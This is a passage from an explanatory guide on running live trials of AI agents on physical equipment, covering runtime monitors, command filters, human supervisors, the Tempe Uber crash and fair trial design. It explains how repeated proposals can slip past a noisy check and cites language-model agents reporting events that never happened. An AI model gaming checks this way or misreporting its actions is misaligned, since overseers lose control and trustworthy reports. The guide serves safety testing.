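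The formula also assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay, but an untrusted agent might be accelerating. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 0.3-second delay, the car needs another 2.4 metres to stop. The delay should also include the time between checks, since a monitor that checks ten times a second may detect the danger a tenth of a second late.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing the agent

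A control barrier function lets a filter change an agent's command only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then finds the command $u$ closest to the agent's command $u_{\text{agent}}$ that satisfies a condition on how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\min_u \ \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma\, h$$

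The equipment may approach the edge, but it has to do so more slowly the closer it gets. The constant $\gamma$ determines how cautious the filter is.

For example, a slow delivery robot that can change speed almost instantly might have to stay at least one metre from a wall. Here $h$ is the distance to the wall minus one metre, and with $\gamma$ at 0.5 per second, the robot's speed towards the wall may not exceed half of $h$. Five metres from the wall, the limit is 2 m/s. If the agent commands 1.5 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged, but it reduces a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s. Two metres from the wall, the limit falls to 0.5 m/s. A car takes longer to slow down, so its $h$ would have to account for braking distance.

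The agent keeps issuing commands while the filter is active, so a trial shows more of its behaviour than it would after a complete takeover. As with the robot arm that safety software slowed down, the log has to record the agent's original commands, because an agent that the filter slowed on every approach to a wall might never hit one, even if it would have without the filter.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of this kind of filter. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some systems it is hard to guarantee an answer in time. Constraints can conflict and leave no permitted command. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off, which makes the commands jump and wears out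 the equipment. A team that uses such a filter should therefore still have a fallback controller, at least for when the filter finds no answer.

### Agents that try again after a refusal

Language models often propose another action when a check rejects the first, and some planning programs generate many candidates and take one that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) showed how this can defeat a check that looks reliable.

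Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. If an agent makes ten bad proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that the check admits at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With 50 proposals, it is 0.92. The agent doesn't have to be looking for a loophole, because repeated attempts are enough.

The chance depends on how often the check's errors coincide. It stays at 5% if the check makes the same mistake on all ten proposals or on none, and rises to 50% if it never errs on more than one of them. A fixed limit that refuses every setpoint above 6 °C will refuse the same request however often the agent sends it. Repeated requests are more dangerous when the check involves chance, as with a noisy measurement, a simulation with random disturbances or a second language model that reviews each proposal.

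Limiting the number of attempts helps, and Joo and Kim ended a run after five refusals in a row. But with a 5% error rate per attempt, five independent attempts would still leave a 23% chance of at least one error, which is far too high for a dangerous action.

Wan and colleagues fix this by having the monitor certify a whole set of actions before it checks any of the agent's proposals. In the cold store, the monitor might establish with 95% confidence that the air is between 4.7 and 5.3 °C. Engineers have already worked out which setpoints are safe at each temperature, and the monitor permits only those that are safe throughout the estimated range, perhaps setpoints from 4 to 5.5 °C. An unsafe setpoint can get through only if the true temperature is outside the estimated range, and the chance of that is 5% however many proposals the agent makes.

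A 5% chance at every decision would still add up over a trial of 200 commands, so the confidence statement has to cover the whole trial. If the monitor calculates the set by fixed rules, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta$$

where $\Gamma$ is the chance that the state estimate is wrong at any time during the trial, and $\eta$ is the risk left over from the engineers' analysis of the system and its fallback. To keep $\Gamma$ at 1% over 200 decisions by dividing it equally, the team would need an error rate of only 0.005% for each one.

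The bound doesn't depend on the agent, so a team could in principle replace the language model halfway through the trial without redoing this part of the safety argument. A worse model would only cause more refusals and takeovers. But the bound requires that the agent have no other route to the equipment and that nothing it reports, such as high confidence, can make the monitor relax its rules. The team would also have to restart its performance measurements after the replacement, because the earlier results describe a different agent.

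### When the sensors can't tell two states apart

A certified set is only as good as the monitor's knowledge of the system. Suppose a setpoint of 6 °C is safe while the cold store's fan is running and unsafe when the fan has failed. Wan and colleagues show that any monitor in this position has to satisfy

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the monitor certifies something unsafe when the fan has failed, and $\beta$ is the chance that it withholds the 6 °C setpoint when the fan is working. The quantity $\delta$ measures how well the monitor's data distinguish the two cases. It ranges from 0, if the cases look identical in the data, to 1, if they never look alike.

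If the only sensor hangs by the door and reads the same in both cases, $\delta$ is 0. A monitor that permits 6 °C on 95% of the days when the fan works will then make an unsafe decision on at least 95% of the days when the fan doesn't work. Better software can't lower that rate, but a second sensor near the fan could. If it raised $\delta$ to 0.9, the inequality would allow a rate as low as 5%.

Without a new sensor, the team can limit the agent to setpoints that are safe in both cases, have a technician check the fan before every session, or leave the fallback in control whenever the fan's condition is in doubt. Each option restricts the trial.

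These results are mathematical and were not tested on equipment. Wan and colleagues also treat the older designs as special cases. The original Simplex handles a single command and assumes that the monitor has exact information about the state. A barrier function already defines a whole set of permitted commands, so retries don't weaken it as long as its model and state information are right.

### A pendulum and a rover

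Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems on real hardware. In both, the agent and the monitor ran in separate virtual machines on one computer. The agent's machine could not reach the motors directly.

The pendulum's agent was a small neural network trained in simulation. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability. The fallback took over and steadied the pole, and then the network resumed control. Computing the network's output took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle, so the monitor also checked for late outputs.

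The researchers' monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the state that the next command would produce, because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was a conservative estimate. They also simulated the fallback from many points on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and the pendulum always recovered. Skipping the prediction never caused a failure in their experiments, but they advise other designers to include it. On a vehicle with a smaller margin, one bad command could lead to a state from which the fallback can't recover.

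The second system was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor and measured its distance from the walls with a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second.

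The network could normally command no more than 1 m/s, so the two speed caps had no effect on an ordinary run. To test the caps, the researchers doubled the network's output, as an attacker might. The rover weaved from side to side and the caps slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

Two features of this design would need attention in a live test. First, the researchers kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's 1 m/s limit, but a monitor shouldn't rely on the agent to behave well, and that limit no longer applied in the attack experiment. Second, the agent and the monitor used the same laser scanner, so neither would react if it missed a glass door.

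### A delivery robot whose simulator was too kind

Jäger and colleagues tested how far ahead a monitor has to look. Their wheeled robot had to stay within a metre of a planned path, as a parcel robot on a pavement might. They used two fallback controllers separately, then together, with the monitor choosing between them. They introduced faults to force takeovers.

The monitor worked in steps of 0.05 seconds. In an idealised simulation, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. In a more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the monitor seemed to need to look ten steps ahead. The researchers then drove the real robot in circles of three sizes. The table combines their results for all three circles and every arrangement of the fallback controllers.

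| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in the detailed simulation | Largest deviation on the real robot | Takeovers on the real robot | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.3 m | 11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.2 m | 2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

The half-second setting that worked in simulation failed three times on the real robot, each time when the monitor could choose between the two fallback controllers. At least one of these violations happened after the monitor switched directly to the faster controller. A team that set its monitor from the simulation alone would have had too small a margin.

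Takeovers like these, with deliberate faults and nobody at risk, are a good way to estimate how often a monitor fails, but the sample has to be large. The longest look-ahead had no violations in 70 takeovers, yet its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4% at the 95% confidence level. To claim a rate of at most 1%, the figure in the pharmacy's risk estimate, a team would need about 300 successful takeovers in a row. Both figures hold only if the takeovers are independent and resemble those in the live trial.

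Finally, the robot drove an urban test track three times under a neural network that had learned from a human driver. The monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead, which was between the setting that had failed earlier and the one that had worked. The largest deviation was 0.41 metres. The researchers reported one brief takeover per run, excluding those at the start and end of the track, which they attributed to discontinuities in the path. They also reported a false takeover in the circle tests, after the navigation software had recalculated the route.

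Pilots can serve as the fallback too. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the following year that the safety pilots on board had not needed to take over during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the lack of pilot takeovers doesn't show how often automatic safeguards stepped in or how close the aircraft came to their limits.

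### What a takeover hides

A takeover protects people and equipment by ending the situation that the testers most need to understand. If the monitor brakes 24.3 metres from an obstacle, the testers can't tell whether the agent would have braked at 24 metres or driven straight into it. The earlier the monitor acts, the less they learn about what the agent would have done. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, Jäger and colleagues' robot never strayed more than 0.7 metres, so those tests provide no data on how an agent behaves between 0.7 metres and the limit.

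Takeovers also hide small steering errors like those that accumulated in Haq and colleagues' simulated drives. A monitor that corrects the car every few seconds would keep these errors from building up, and the agent would resume each time from a good position that it hadn't reached by itself.

Suppose a car approaches stopped traffic 500 times in a trial, and the monitor takes over 20 times, with no collisions. The developers then re-simulate the recorded scene from each takeover 100 times, with small variations. The simulated car always hits something in five of the scenes, hits something half the time in three, and always stops in the other twelve. The expected number of collisions is therefore 6.5.

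| What the team counts | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Actual collisions | 0 in 500 | How well the agent and the monitor work together |
| Every takeover as a failure | 20 in 500, or 4% | How early the monitor acts |
| Collisions in the replays | 6.5 in 500, or 1.3% | How realistic the simulator is |

The first figure says little about the agent, since a good monitor, like a good command filter, can make a bad one look safe.

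Counting every takeover as a failure requires no simulator and doesn't let anyone explain a takeover away. But it treats an agent that was about to brake gently the same as one that hadn't detected the traffic. The count also depends on the monitor's settings, so two agents can be compared only if they ran with the same settings. It may still be too low, since the agent can fail in ways the monitor doesn't check for.

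Replays can separate the harmless takeovers from the serious ones, but they rely on the simulator in states close to the limit of what the system can recover from, where the simulator is hardest to check. Jäger and colleagues' simulator gave overly optimistic results in those states. Developers can check their own simulator by recreating some of the recorded situations on a closed track with a soft dummy obstacle, letting the agent continue, and comparing the outcomes with the replays.

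The team should report both figures, along with the monitor's settings and any harm that occurred despite a takeover. In this example, the safety decision should use the 4% figure until the track tests support a lower one. The gap between 4% and 1.3% suggests either that the monitor takes over earlier than necessary or that the simulator understates the risk.

Leaving the agent running in shadow mode for a few seconds after a takeover also helps. If it commands hard braking a tenth of a second after the takeover, it had probably detected the danger. Its later commands are less informative, as in any shadow run.

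Takeovers can also distort performance figures. Suppose the cold-store agent saves €4 by letting the store warm up, and cooling it again under the fallback then costs an extra €3. If the team counts only the hours when the agent was in control, it will report a saving of €4, although the hospital saved only €1. The agent's results should include the cost of any recovery it made necessary.

Some takeovers should be excluded, such as one caused by a broken sensor cable. As with the stopping rules, the team should decide what to exclude before the trial starts, and it should publish how many takeovers it excluded.

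## People who supervise the test

A runtime monitor checks only for dangers its designers anticipated, so a live test usually also needs a person who can take control. This is a safety driver in a car, a safety pilot in an aircraft, and the operators in a plant. A remote supervisor does the same job over a data link, sometimes for many machines at once.

Supervisors have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, act, and bring the equipment back under control. A pharmacist supervising the cold store might see the air at 6.8 °C and rising, check whether somebody has left the door open, switch the agent off and watch the temperature come down. That could take half an hour, while a safety driver may have to go through the same steps in three seconds.

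### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 experiments in which people took control of a car from its automation (*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 2019). They measured the time from an alert or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This measure leaves out the time the driver then needs to get the car back under control.

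The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, averaged over 520 measurements. Individual means ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the longest in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally take longer when they have more time. Comparisons within experiments show what else matters:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
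| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Being able to anticipate the takeover | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of only a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

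Drivers in real test cars may take over faster than people in a simulator. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers may have been more alert, but the manufacturers may also have measured the time differently.

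An average response time doesn't show how long the slowest responses take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for reaction times, about one takeover in 20 would take longer than 5.7 seconds.

A bigger problem for test teams is that the car prompted the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 measurements. An agent that has missed a hazard can't alert the supervisor to it, so the experiments provide much less evidence about how long a supervisor needs to notice a failure when the agent gives no alert.

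### How much time the hazard allows

The time available to a supervisor ends when even an immediate response would come too late. The examples below use values from earlier sections.

| Setting | Situation | Time left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A pedestrian is 40 metres ahead of a car that is moving at 54 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s² | 1.4 seconds |
| Robot cell | A hand is 30 cm from an arm that is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s² | 0.1 seconds |
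| Cold store | The air is at 5 °C and warming by 0.1 °C a minute, and the compressor needs eight minutes to stop the rise | 22 minutes |

In the car, a driver who takes 1.14 seconds to react would stop just in time, but one who takes 2.72 seconds would reach the pedestrian before touching the brake.

A supervisor could not have pressed a stop button in time to save the hand in the robot cell. At this speed, the automatic protection, which reacts in 0.15 seconds, had to keep the robot 1.48 metres from a person. The same formula gives about 4 metres for a human reaction time of 1.14 seconds and about 8 metres for 2.72 seconds. A supervisor with a finger already on the button might react faster than a driver, but people near the robot still have to rely mainly on automatic protection.

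The cold store leaves plenty of time to act, but a pharmacist who checks the display once an hour could miss the whole event. The store therefore needs an alarm with a carefully chosen threshold. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers generally go better when drivers have some time to spare, but drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Pharmacists would probably also dismiss an alarm set at 5.5 °C as false if it sounded at every delivery.

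### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

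| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other", with no predicted path that crosses the car's | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
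| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and recognises an emergency | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The driver's steering disengages it, at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

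Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its safety systems active and ideal sensors, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

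Uber's software also delayed emergency braking by one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. Uber expected the driver to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². On those figures, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and let the braking build up four times as fast.

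The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same street during the previous lap. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

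Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience managing it. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the previous year. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

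The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had technical or practical reasons for disabling Volvo's braking, delaying its own and removing the second crew member, but together these decisions left one person as the main protection against a software mistake.

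### Why a better agent can make its supervisor less attentive

When a machine rarely fails, people tend to monitor it less closely and are worse at detecting its failures. Researchers call this automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is less of a problem in simple tasks.

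Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its alert supervisor misses 1% of those mistakes. One mistake then gets through every 10,000 miles. An improved agent makes a dangerous mistake only every 1,000 miles, but the supervisor has started to daydream and misses 20%. One mistake now gets through every 5,000 miles, so the better agent has doubled the risk. (These numbers are invented.)

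The experiments don't show how large this effect is in a real trial. A laboratory can't easily wait weeks for one failure, so its participants usually face failures much more often than a safety driver does. In 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies, participants experienced more than one experimental condition, and people are faster the second time they take over. The results may therefore understate the delay at the first serious failure in a month. But professional drivers in real traffic have stronger reasons to stay alert than volunteers in a simulator.

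Some evidence also comes from real vehicles. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports more fatigue and mental underload in an experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track. The Tempe crash is harder to interpret, because NTSB treats the driver's distraction as typical of complacency, but she was also deliberately breaking the rules by streaming television. Still, she probably wouldn't have tried it in a car that needed correcting every minute.

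A team therefore shouldn't reuse an old estimate of how often its supervisors miss mistakes after it improves the agent.

### Working procedures

After the crash, Uber changed how it selected, trained and supervised its crews. The table compares its procedures and some other common ones with the evidence for them.

| Procedure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | At least 30 hours of instruction, written and driving tests, and annual recertification | It teaches necessary skills, but the Tempe driver had completed three weeks of training and won a performance award |
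| Short shifts | At most four hours in the driver's seat, with a break after two | Plausible protection against fatigue, which was not a factor in Tempe |
| Two-person crew | One person watches the road while the other takes notes and acts as a second observer | NTSB's analysis of the crash, not a controlled comparison |
| Attention monitoring | A camera triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a supervisor reviews the video | The Tempe driver's long glances would have given such a system many chances to react |
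| No handheld devices | Drivers individually sign the phone policy | Experiments found that a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to a takeover |
| Practised takeovers | Drivers respond to staged hazards on a closed course | Experiments found that the second takeover is a second faster, but not how long the improvement lasts |
| Independent stop control | A switch that works even if the agent has crashed | Engineers can test it directly |
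| Authority to stop | Any Uber employee can ask for testing to be suspended | Sensible, but its effect is unmeasured |

A second person helps only if neither assumes the other is watching. Each needs a defined task, and the driver shouldn't have to look at a screen to record what happened. The second person can also speak up when the driver reaches for a phone. In the pharmacy, a second pharmacist could check the temperature record at fixed times without staying in the room.

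Attention monitors have to measure attention itself. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that the usual method, checking whether the driver is handling the steering wheel, is inadequate, and that no performance standards exist for driver monitoring. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze is better, but a driver can look straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else.

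A team can also use drills to measure how often supervisors fail. On a closed course, the team can introduce faults, such as late braking towards a foam dummy, when the driver doesn't expect them, and record how long each step takes. If drivers handle 60 out of 60 independent drills correctly, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level. Drivers who know drills are coming will also be more alert than usual. The team can partly correct for this by placing a few drills late in long, uneventful sessions.

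The stop control should bypass the agent's computer. In Uber's car, the driver could disengage the software by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Before each session, the team can freeze the agent's software and check that the control still works. Stopping the agent also has to leave the equipment in a safe state. Cutting the power to the cold store's compressor would spoil the medicine, so its stop button should block the agent's commands and restore the 5 °C setpoint.

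Supervisors also need to know that nobody will blame them for stopping too early. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software made an error such as misclassifying something. That rule gives testers more of the agent's behaviour to study, but it leaves the driver very little time to react. It is safer for drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and for testers to use re-simulation afterwards to estimate what the agent would have done. Companies shouldn't reward drivers for few takeovers or penalise them for unnecessary ones.

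### Robotaxis and remote staff in 2026

In robotaxi services, companies are moving supervisors out of the car. Waymo has 70 remote assistants, half of them contractors in the Philippines, for 3,000 vehicles, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, which draws on the companies' disclosures. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants hold driving licences and must pass drug and alcohol tests. They help work out where a stuck car should go next, but they don't steer it.

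Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis directly. In a letter to US Senator Ed Markey, quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, the company described this as a last resort, limited to 10 mph. With a half-second delay in the data link, a car at that speed travels a little over two metres before it responds, compared with ten metres at 45 mph.

An assistant who covers 43 cars can't watch all of them closely enough to prevent a sudden collision. Assistants mostly help when a car has recognised that it needs help, which would not have saved the woman in Tempe. Many cars can also need help at once, for example after a power cut. If 300 of the 3,000 cars asked for help at the same moment and each request took two minutes, the last cars would wait about eight minutes for one of the 70 assistants.

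Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much supervision a service has, because a car with no one in the driver's seat may still have someone supervising it from a car behind or from a remote desk. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed in January 2026 that its robotaxis in Austin had no safety monitor in the car. Futurism cites a report by Electrek that the monitors appeared to be following in other cars instead. By August, the fleet seemed to be driving without supervision, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

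Tesla refused to give Markey the number of remote takeovers, calling it a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that companies have an incentive to hide such figures because they would reveal how limited the vehicles are. A team that wants to know what its agent can do alone should count every remote intervention, including advice, because a car may complete a trip only with help.

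The safest arrangement for a first trial is one supervisor per machine, close enough to see it and stop it directly. Remote supervision is much better suited to a slow process such as the cold store, provided the store returns to its safe setpoint if the connection fails.

### Reading the instruments

The driving software in Tempe reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a supervisor who relied on its reports and alerts would have thought everything was fine until just before the crash.

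Language-model agents add another difficulty because they can describe events that never happened, as they did in the Korean plant. Suppose the cold-store agent writes, "I have lowered the setpoint to 5 °C and the temperature is stable," but the refrigeration controller still shows a setpoint of 6 °C and a separate thermometer reads 6.9 °C and rising. A pharmacist who has only the agent's message would not intervene.

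The supervisor's main display should show measurements and the setpoint read directly from the controller, each with the time it was read. At least one sensor should be independent of those the agent uses. The agent's explanation can go on a second screen, which the supervisor opens after judging the readings, because people can accept a machine's advice too readily. The explanation may still help the supervisor work out why something went wrong. For example, if the agent gives an open door as the cause, somebody can check the door.

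People's accounts also need to be checked against recorded data. The Tempe driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log recorded no interaction at that time, and streaming records showed that a television show was still playing.

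## Running the trial with the agent in control

Once the limits, the monitor and the supervisors are ready, the agent can take control. The team now has to run a fair experiment as well as a safe one, because a trial in which nothing breaks can still leave everyone unsure whether the agent did any good. The work follows much the same order in a cold store as in a fusion laboratory:

1. Write down what the trial will measure and what will stop it.
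2. Record how the equipment behaves under normal control.
3. Test the stop and the return to normal control.
4. Hand over to the agent without a jump in commands.
5. Run the agent without changing it.
6. Restore the original settings and watch the equipment settle.
7. Check the results against independent instruments.

### Before the agent takes over

The pharmacy might choose electricity cost per day as its main measure. It would also count minutes when the air is outside 3 to 7 °C, refused commands, takeovers and compressor starts. It should name the main measure in advance. If a team compares 20 unrelated measures and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

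The team should fix the trial's length beforehand and end it early only if the safety rules require it. If they check the savings every evening and stop at the first good result, that result will often be due to chance.

The baseline has to come from the same meters and the same kinds of day as the trial, and from after any repairs, because preparing a plant for an agent often improves it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by Google, DeepMind and the building-controls supplier Trane at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. While preparing the sites, engineers also tuned the existing rule-based controllers. If the team had used the previous year's energy bills as its baseline, the agent would have received credit for that tuning.

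To test the stop, engineers can connect a dummy agent that always requests 5 °C, the value already in use. They then press the stop button, pull out the network cable and crash the dummy, and time how long normal control takes to resume in each case. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the rule-based controller ran the plant unless an operator flipped a switch to give the agent control. The system removed the agent if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action, and only a person could give it control again.

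### Handing over and handing back

An agent can jolt the equipment if its first command is far from the current one. The usual remedy is to start at the current value and move towards the agent's choice in permitted steps. In the cold store, the agent's first command would be 5 °C, the value already in use.

Handing control back to the conventional controller needs the same care. Many conventional controllers keep a running sum of past errors and act on it. If one is on standby while the agent holds a temperature different from the controller's setpoint, the sum can grow all day, and the controller may drive a heater to full power as soon as it regains control. Engineers prevent this by making the standby controller track the commands actually in use, so that its first command matches the agent's last.

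A learned agent also has to be trained for the state in which it takes over. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained agents to control a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device that holds hot, electrically charged gas (plasma) with magnetic fields. A traditional controller formed the plasma before the agent took over, which in one run happened after 87 milliseconds. For a test with two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, the researchers changed the simulated handover state to match. In their basic test, the agent returned the plasma to its handover condition before reducing the current and shutting down.

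### Running, restoring and checking

The team should freeze the agent for the whole trial, though this can be difficult. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers began the main experiment on 13 February, after a pilot test. They updated the agent on 7 March because a heat lamp had not represented the building's internal heat properly, and again on 13 March to help it generalise better. Both changes were reasonable, but they meant that the experiment covered three agents, the second of which ran for only six days.

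Some agents are meant to keep learning while they operate. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent every day, so their result describes the whole process of running and retraining rather than any single version of the agent. Du and colleagues let an agent adapt within approved bounds during an experiment, but experts must evaluate and approve any lasting change to its memory or skills before it is made. This suits a trial well, because approved changes can wait until the trial ends.

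Afterwards, the team restores the original settings, as Joo and Kim's software did after each run in Korea, and keeps recording for a while. If the electricity cost stays low without the agent, something else probably lowered it.

The last step catches errors that affect both the agent and the log. One of Luo and colleagues' agents learned that a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The agent could therefore set the chiller to 47 °F to bring the supply water to its limit of 45 °F. This works if the pipe sensor is right, but if it reads 2 °F too low, the water is too warm and the log won't show it. A technician with a calibrated thermometer could check the sensor in minutes.

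Degrave and colleagues report that the edge of the plasma stayed within about 0.75 cm of its target on average. They calculated the edge's position from magnetic measurements, and that calculation typically agrees with camera images to within 1 cm. The agent clearly met its 2 cm goal, but the measurement is too imprecise for the second decimal place to mean much.

### The first time, place and load

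The first session should take place when a mistake would do little harm and people are around to correct it. For the cold store, that means a weekday morning in mild weather, with no delivery due and an engineer in the building. A nearly empty store puts little medicine at risk, but its air warms faster because there is less cold mass inside, so a half-full store with cheap stock is a reasonable compromise.

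An agent is likely to show its largest gains when demand on the equipment is low. Luo and colleagues found that their agent saved more energy when it was cool outside and the building needed little cooling. On hot, busy days it still beat the old controller, but by less. They suggest this is because an agent has few choices when equipment is running near full capacity. A trial run only in cool weather would therefore have overstated the savings to expect in hot weather.

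The team can still start with easy conditions if it lists the harder ones in advance and tests the agent under them before the trial ends. For the pharmacy, these might be a delivery day, a hot afternoon and a full store. If the trial misses any of them, its results apply only to the conditions it covered.

### Weighting the results by normal use

A trial that has covered several conditions in the wrong proportions can be corrected. The team works out the saving $s_k$ in each condition $k$ and weights it by $w_k$, the share of normal use that the condition accounts for:

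$$S = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

Suppose the pharmacy gets these (invented) results:

| Condition | Share of trial days | Share of a normal year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and quiet | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Cool with deliveries | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Warm | 10% | 40% | 2% |

The plain average over the trial is 9.8%. With the weights of a normal year, it is

$$0.3 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.2\%$$

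Even that figure overstates the saving on the annual bill if the system uses more electricity on warm days. If it uses twice as much as on cool days, the annual saving falls to 5.0%.

The correction relies most on warm days, but a 60-day trial would include only six, three under each controller. If daily results vary by 10%, the standard error of the 2% figure is about 8 percentage points. The pharmacy should therefore schedule extra warm days, because weighting can't make up for missing data.

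Luo and colleagues used the same idea to compare the two controllers. They grouped the hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted each difference by the time spent in that group. This method is weaker because the agent can influence the load. If the agent supplies warmer water and so removes less heat, that hour may count as a low-load hour and be compared with hours that needed less cooling. It is safer to group hours by things the agent can't affect, such as the weather, the time of day and the number of deliveries.

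### Switching between the agent and normal control

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the agent's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Switchback trials avoid most of this problem by alternating between the agent and normal control on the same equipment. Luo and colleagues switched daily for three months at each site, so both controllers ran in similar weather.

Strict alternation can still bias the comparison. If the pharmacy gets a large delivery every second Tuesday, the deliveries are 14 days apart and always fall on the same controller's days. It is better to group the days in pairs and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair the agent gets. Staff may also close the door more carefully when they know the agent is in control. Only the supervisor has to know, so the people unloading boxes need not be told.

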